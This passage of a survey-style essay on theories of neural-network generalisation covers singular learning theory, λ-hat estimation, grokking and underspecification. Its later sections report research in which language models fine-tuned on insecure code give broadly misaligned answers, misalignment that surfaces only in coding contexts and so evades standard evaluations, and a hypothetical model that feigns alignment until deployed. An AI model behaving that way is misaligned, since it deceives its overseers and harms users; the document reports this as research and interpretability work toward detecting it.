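Vaintrob's earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, makes an objection that doesn't depend on the value of λ in any one example. The limit depends on the exact shape of the expected loss, and tiny changes to that shape can remove a singularity. If the excess loss is w⁴, for instance, λ is 1/4. Adding 0.0001w² makes the minimum quadratic, with λ = 1/2. But the added term is smaller than w⁴ until the excess loss falls to about 10^−8, so a learner with far fewer than 100 million examples behaves as if λ were still 1/4. The theorem is true of both losses, but the λ it gives for the second describes learning only with far more data than this learner has.

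Real weight matrices seem to be almost singular in this way. The exact results for linear networks give a low λ when some of the true matrix's singular values (the strengths with which it acts in different directions) are zero. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the i-th largest singular value of a matrix in a trained network is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the thousandth value is still about 6% of the first. There is no gap between the values that matter and those that are zero, and Vaintrob argues that predictions that assume such a gap get even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

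Defenders of the theory reply that physicists and statisticians often use asymptotic expansions well outside the range where they are proven to hold, and that only experiments can show where they fail. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects the theory simply because it involves a limit, but it also means that nobody can assume the expansion works for a particular network without testing it.

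*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) avoids the problem by defining the learning coefficient at a chosen loss tolerance instead of in the limit of zero tolerance. The effective parameter count is then twice this coefficient. For the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², the effective count is about half a parameter at a tolerance of 0.0001 and close to one parameter at 10^−12.

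### Computing λ-hat

The method that Lau and colleagues introduced estimates λ-hat by starting from the trained weights w\* and wandering around them. The sampler, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes many small steps. Each step combines a move downhill on the training loss, a pull back towards w\* whose strength is a number γ, and some random noise. The size of the noise is set so that weights with excess loss K turn up with probability proportional to exp(−nK/ln n), apart from the effect of the pull. Then

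λ-hat = (n / ln n) × (average training loss along the walk − training loss at w\*)

The formula works because the loss rises more along the walk when low-loss weights are scarce. If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the average excess loss along the walk is λ ln n/n, and multiplying by n/ln n recovers λ. With 50,000 examples, n/ln n is about 4,600, so an average rise of 0.02 in the loss gives a λ-hat of about 92.

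This arithmetic also shows why a λ-hat far below half the number of weights is weak evidence of singularities. For the classifier with a million weights, BIC's assumptions imply a λ of 500,000, and λ-hat would reach that value only if the loss rose by 108 on average. Guessing among ten categories gives a loss of only 2.3, so λ-hat cannot exceed about 10,600, whatever the geometry, as long as the sampled networks do no worse on average than guessing.

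The pull towards w\* affects the result too. In a quadratic bowl, a direction with curvature h contributes

½ × c / (c + γ), where c = nh / ln n

to λ-hat. This is half the effective dimensionality that Maddox and colleagues used, with γ in place of their constant z. Directions with c well below γ hardly count, even though the exact λ would give each of them a full 1/2. A stronger pull therefore lowers λ-hat, while a weak one may let the walk drift into a different region.

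The estimate also depends on the length of the walk and the size of its steps. A short walk may not have spread out yet, which makes λ-hat too low, and large steps can make it too high or send the loss to infinity. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the walk may find weights with a lower loss than w\*, which can even make λ-hat negative.

Lakkapragada estimated λ-hat for models whose exact λ is known, using walks of 2,000 steps. One family consisted of linear networks that pass 100 inputs through r hidden units to 100 outputs. The theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r², and the estimates followed a curve with the terms 87.3r − 0.429r². The curve has the right shape, but these coefficients are about 13% and 14% too small, respectively.

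The other family was ordinary polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, fitted to 500 points. These are regular models, so λ should be about half the degree. The estimates were lower, and they fell further when the inputs were confined to a narrower interval. Lakkapragada attributes this to singularities, arguing that different polynomials may agree on a restricted interval. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, however short.

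A better explanation is that some directions are almost flat. When the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x^50 by 1 produces a mean squared change in the output of less than 10^−32, which no realistic sample could detect. (Above degree 499, the training loss on 500 points also has exactly flat directions, but the expected loss does not.) This model is regular but has a low λ-hat, which supports Vaintrob's warning against treating every low value as a sign of a singularity.

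### Stages of training and grokking

Most experiments with λ-hat look at how it changes during training. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* describes how Hoogland and colleagues tracked it while transformers learned and used the changes to divide training into stages. Many of these stages coincided with interpretable changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. Wang and colleagues used refined versions of λ-hat to follow how individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, specialised. These results are useful whether or not the exact limit applies, because they depend on differences between successive estimates made in the same way. They show that the geometry of the loss and the behaviour of the network change together, but not which drives the other.

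The best-known abrupt change is *grokking*, in which a network fits its training set early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then starts to get them right. The standard task is addition modulo a prime p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by p. With p = 53 there are 2,809 possible questions. A network can memorise the answers it has seen or learn a rule that works for every question.

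The free energy suggests why a network might learn the rule rather than memorise the answers. Storing each answer separately should require precise settings for more weights than a rule does, and so give a higher λ-hat. Lakkapragada reports that Nina Panickssery and Vaintrob found in 2023 that λ-hat grew in proportion to p in networks that had learned the rule, whereas a full table of answers grows with p². *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* describes the result as λ-hat tracking the length of the learned algorithm's description in both memorising and generalising networks. This is probably the most direct evidence that λ-hat captures something relevant to generalisation.

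Singular learning theory doesn't explain the delay in grokking between memorising the training set and generalising. The transitions its theorems describe happen as the number of examples grows, but in grokking the training set stays the same and only the number of training steps increases. A Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset doesn't depend on training time. A network that has only memorised is usually far from any minimum of the expected loss, so its λ-hat describes only the training loss.

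Lakkapragada tried to connect the two kinds of transition by borrowing chemistry's Arrhenius law, which relates the speed of a reaction to an energy barrier. He hypothesised that the time between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the questions, and 168 grokked. The logarithm of the time was weakly related to the change in free energy, with a negative slope. He counts this as support, although the formula as printed implies a positive slope. In a second test, on 60 very small networks that pass through several transitions, the direction of the relationship depended on how he detected the transitions, and he calls the result inconclusive.

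The choice of quantity may be part of the problem. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them, so a very favourable change can still be slow if the barrier is high. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work.

Vaintrob prefers an account of grokking that doesn't involve singularities. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points to an analysis of modular addition that uses *mean-field theory*, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many particles with their average effect. The analysis's predictions matched experiments with noisy gradient descent. To a first approximation, each hidden unit's weights behave like a random draw from one fixed distribution, and the network gets the answer nearly right because the errors of many units average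 out.

The leading part of the free energy then comes from the number of units and the shape of that distribution. Its coefficient is an integral and may be irrational, whereas λ is always rational. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* takes the opposite approach and gives exact values of λ for shallow networks with quadratic activation functions. Vaintrob accepts that singularities can explain λ-hat in models this symmetrical and in models with around 20 parameters. He also thinks they may matter in small parts of larger models, once one has accounted for the many ordinary directions.

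Comparisons between architectures are less encouraging than comparisons within one. In a side experiment on fitting a sine wave, Lakkapragada compared a wide ReLU network, chosen to represent memorisation, with a linear model built from sine and cosine functions, chosen to represent generalisation. The ReLU network had the smaller λ-hat. One would expect this from Skalse's argument, because λ describes how easily an architecture can refine a solution, and the same solution may be harder or easier to refine in a different architecture.

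### What λ-hat measures

λ-hat is the rate at which the volume of good weights near a trained network shrinks as the tolerance tightens, at the tolerance where the sampler operates. Nothing in that description requires a singularity. A low value may come from weights that have exactly no effect, from a loss that rises more slowly than a quadratic, or from ordinary curvature too weak for the data to detect. All of these leave more good weights around the solution, and for a Bayesian learner the volume is what counts. Vaintrob accepts this part of the theory and expects it to survive if singularities turn out to be a minor cause.

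λ-hat is the rate at which volume is lost as the tolerance shrinks, but the description length of a network and the penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound depend on the total lost down to the current tolerance, so one has to add up λ-hat over the whole range. If λ-hat is constant, the total is λ-hat times ln n, as in the free energy formula. If it grows as the square of ln n, as Vaintrob conjectures for the tanh network before λ-hat levels off, the total is a third of the current λ-hat times ln n. Two networks with the same current λ-hat can therefore differ greatly in how far one could compress them.

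The link to test error is also less well established for networks trained by gradient descent than for Bayesian learners. Muta and Imaizumi note that all earlier evidence linking the local λ to generalisation outside the Bayesian setting was empirical. Their bound uses the exact λ rather than the estimate.

Repeating the measurement at different tolerances can test whether a singularity causes a particular low λ-hat. As the tolerance tightens, λ-hat should stay roughly constant if the limiting geometry governs the network, but keep rising if many weak directions start to matter one after another. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* reports that, in the regimes of interest, λ-hat does not level off as the theory predicts, though Vaintrob presents this partly as an intuition that he has yet to write up.

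## What a theory of generalisation should predict

Researchers who prove uniform bounds, compress networks or estimate λ all say they study generalisation, but they want to predict different quantities. Some of their disputes are about evidence, and others arise because one side has proved a result about a quantity that the other side wasn't trying to predict.

### Four possible targets

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory and the later Rademacher bounds concern the largest gap between training and test error across a whole class of functions. Prior-weighted bounds are meant to certify the performance of the particular network an engineer has trained, and most flatness measures are attempts to gauge the same thing with less computation. Algorithmic stability, the formulas behind double descent, and singular learning theory concern the average error of a learning procedure. Minimum-norm results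 are meant to predict which solution training reaches. Work on simplicity bias has the same purpose, but it gives each function a probability instead of identifying one.

A theory can do what it was designed to do and still look like a failure when judged against a different goal. An engineer who wants a certificate for her million-weight network can fairly complain that a VC bound is vacuous, but the bound may still be close to the best possible one for the whole class.

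*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for a "learning mechanics" built on well-tested approximations and first-principles calculations that closely predict experiments. By this standard, a formula that is nearly right for real networks is more useful than a loose bound that always holds. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak strongly suspects that no full theory exists and that different aspects of deep learning need different approaches.

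A theory of generalisation would be most informative if it predicted the particular solution a network learns. An engineer who knew her network's output on every possible input could work out its error under any distribution with known labels. She would learn much less from its test error, because two networks with the same test error can disagree about every image unlike those in the data distribution.

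### Training on text that is nearly all new

The image classifiers in the random-label experiment trained on the same 50,000 pictures many times. Developers of large language models have far more data, and a model typically processes most of its text about once during the main stage of training.

When a model trains on each document only once, the classical problem of bounding the gap between training and test loss nearly disappears. The model's loss on each new batch, measured before the weights change, is an unbiased estimate of its loss on fresh text, because the current weights don't depend on the documents in that batch. Apart from noise, the training curve is therefore also a test curve, and reading it that way doesn't require uniform convergence. The argument weakens when the training data contains duplicate documents, and it fails when developers later train the model for several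 passes over a small dataset.

Barak adds that language models are typically not overparameterised, because their datasets contain more tokens than the models have parameters. The dataset in Lotfi and colleagues' token-level study had about 170 tokens per weight of LLaMA2-7B. Barak thinks that deep networks are special because of their absolute size, and that a small generalisation gap does not make their performance less mysterious.

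Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi compared networks trained with repeated passes over limited data with networks that saw each example only once. The two kinds behaved similarly until the first began to overfit. If that holds generally, much of the puzzle about test error is why optimisation reduces the loss on fresh data so quickly.

Most users also want something other than a low loss on fresh web text, such as legal advice or working code, often in forms that are rare in the training data. Barak compares the model to a student who learns calculus from exercises and develops internal representations that help with other problems. The student's error on more exercises of the same kind measures only part of what they have learned.

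### Inputs outside the training distribution

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the training data, P, and the distribution of inputs in actual use, Q. Changing a classifier's answers only on a kind of image that never occurs under P doesn't affect its training error, test error or generalisation gap. But if Q contains only such images, its error under Q can be anything from 0% to 100%. A theorem about the error under P can therefore be correct and still allow both extremes.

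The learning coefficient λ has the same limitation, since it depends on the excess loss under P. If some weights affect the output only on inputs that never occur under P, the loss is flat in the directions of those weights, regardless of how they change the output on those inputs.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit data from the first weeks equally well. But in the standard model, 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair of values, and 1.5% with the second.

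They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with equally good test scores that may behave differently on other data. This differs from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong behaviour improves performance on the training data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. If such marks carry information that the rest of the image lacks, the best predictor under P has to use them, so every good training run will produce a model with the same fault. In an underspecified problem, a model that works under Q may be among the best under P, but nothing in the data makes the training procedure return that model rather than another.

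### Fifty networks with one test score

To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested all the networks on corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

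| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNets had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images also didn't reliably predict accuracy on the corrupted images, so choosing the network with the best test score would not have helped.

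However, the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, far more than the differences between networks, so most of the drop was common to all 50. Changing the seed is also a conservative test, because it samples only a few of the models that fit equally well.

The differences were larger in a language experiment. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. They also measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men, and the correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models that were nearly equal on the similarity test thus relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees.

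They also analysed a theoretical case, minimum-norm regression on random features. Two models with independently drawn features have the same test error in the limit of large models and datasets, so an exact formula for test error would give the same value for both. But adding one small, fixed vector to every input, chosen to harm one of the models, can triple that model's error while hardly affecting the other's.

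### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied a shift that developers could easily create by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code on new coding tasks more than 80% of the time, which counts as good generalisation when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

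It also changed in ways unrelated to code. On eight selected open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning harmful or contrary to what people want from it. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Another language model scored the answers, and Betley and colleagues caution that the questions may not predict harm in practice.

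Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. A theory of generalisation therefore has to explain why changing the request, but not the code, changed the model's answers about unrelated subjects.

Researchers later found the effect in other models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how an ordinary evaluation can miss the effect. When the researchers mixed insecure code with harmless conversations, DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed aligned on the standard questions at every mixing ratio. But when an instruction set up a coding context, the model gave misaligned answers, and it gave more of them as the share of insecure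 code grew.

The broad change doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) tried different learning schedules to find other solutions to the same narrow task. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that training favours the broad solution, though the search may have missed others. They could also predict detailed alignment scores after fine-tuning from the internal activations that the test questions produced before fine-tuning, so behaviour under a shift is at least partly predictable.

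### From data to internal structure

In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, including Murfet, want a theory that makes such predictions systematically. They describe a chain in which patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, and that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. They apply this to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Developers mostly work on alignment by choosing training examples or collecting human preferences, so they control only the data at the start of this chain.

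Their main theoretical argument uses the competition between regions of weight space. Suppose the intended behaviour has the lowest loss, while a cruder, misaligned behaviour has a slightly higher loss and a smaller λ. A Bayesian learner prefers the cruder behaviour as long as

n / ln n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

If the differences are 100 and 0.001, this lasts until about 1.4 million examples. So a model can learn the wrong behaviour even from a dataset that perfectly specifies the right one.

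This shows only that such a failure is possible. Nobody has shown that misaligned behaviour generally has the smaller λ, and a preference for simplicity can also help. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on transformers that learned to do linear regression from examples in their input. Gradient descent first approached a simpler solution that generalised, with a lower λ-hat, and later moved to one that memorised.

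Two models that behave identically in training can have different values of λ, because λ depends on the weights and not only on the function they compute. But we can't tell from λ alone what either model will do on other inputs. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland describes a model that pretends to be aligned until it is in use. He looks to interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, to distinguish it from an aligned one. Work on models fine-tuned to write insecure code gives this idea some support. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that this training strengthens, and that suppressing misaligned activations during fine-tuning can substantially reduce the resulting misalignment.

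Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objections that trial and error has been enough so far and that a full understanding may be out of reach. They answer the first with the history of steam engines, which became dangerous at high pressures and eventually required thermodynamics. But that history also supports the first objection. Hoogland recounts that an explosion in Norwich in 1817 led a parliamentary committee to recommend wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before the theory was ready. They answer the second objection by saying that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large models, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that safety may need more understanding than anyone can achieve.

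### Networks as a search for simple programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) proposes what the internal structure might be. He hypothesises that deep learning searches for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a computation built from small steps, each of which uses only a few inputs.

His best evidence comes from networks that researchers have taken apart. After grokking, a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 places them around a circle and adds their angles. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a detector for dog heads takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. There is also less direct evidence. The number of parameters needed to approximate an arbitrary smooth function grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but a network of modest size can represent any function that a modest circuit of logic gates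 computes. The success of practical networks therefore implies that real problems have special structure, though not that the structure must be program-like.

If the hypothesis is right, it explains the random-label experiment the same way the compression bounds do. It also distinguishes networks that compute the same function. Furman points out that their gradients can differ, so they may respond differently to the same fine-tuning even though they perform equally well on every test.

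He presents this as a hypothesis with two large gaps. Nobody has defined what a program is in a continuous space of weights, where one mechanism can blend smoothly into another. Researchers also don't know how gradient descent could find good programs when known methods of searching for them take exponential time. He suspects degeneracy is part of the answer to both.

Simplicity can't fully explain generalisation either. In a discussion of the essay, Furman notes that a short program can compute a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Gradient descent can't learn such a function in a reasonable time. If it could, it would break the cryptography that relies on these functions. Most trained networks also look far messier than his examples. He replies that researchers may be examining them at the wrong level, like neuroscientists who probe a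 microprocessor's transistors to find its software. He may be right, but this reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

### What one can prove about a shift

A defender of the older targets can answer that a guarantee under P is still worth having. Many systems do meet roughly the data they trained on, and a model that fails there is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. Such guarantees can also be informative for the right kind of training. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, studied classifiers that first learn a representation of images without labels and then fit a simple classifier on top. They imagine giving a few training images wrong labels and split the generalisation gap into three drops in accuracy, all measured against the true labels:

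| Accuracy on | Example | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, all labels correct | 90% | |
| Training images, after corrupting 5% of labels | 89% | 1 point |
| The mislabelled images alone | 86% | 3 points |
| New images | 85% | 1 point |

The figures are illustrative. The middle drop measures memorisation, and it is large for a network that memorises wrong labels. Bansal and colleagues proved that this drop is small if the final classifier is simple compared with the number of examples, however complex the representation is. In their experiments the other two drops were always small, and the resulting bounds were often non-vacuous on CIFAR-10.

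The defender can add that no theory could promise more without an assumption about the shift, since a classifier's answers on inputs that never occur under P are unconstrained. With an assumption, a same-distribution guarantee becomes useful again. If the correct labels stay the same and no input is more than r times as common under Q as under P, then

error under Q ≤ r × error under P

An error of 5% becomes at most 20% when r is 4, but when r is 20 the bound is 100%, which rules out no error rate. If instead 90% of inputs still follow P and the rest are entirely new, the error is at most 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%.

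Furman mentions a guarantee that seems to avoid any such assumption. *Solomonoff induction* is an ideal learner that averages the predictions of all programs, weighting each K-bit program by about 2^−K. The average therefore gives any sequence of data at least 2^−K times the probability that a given K-bit program gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss on any sequence is at most K bits more than that program's, even if the pattern changes halfway through.

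But nobody can compute this learner, and its guarantee is only relative to other programs. The guarantee also limits the total loss over the whole sequence, so the learner may make many of its mistakes just after a change. The learner recovers because it sees the correct answer after every prediction, but a network with fixed weights gets no such corrections.
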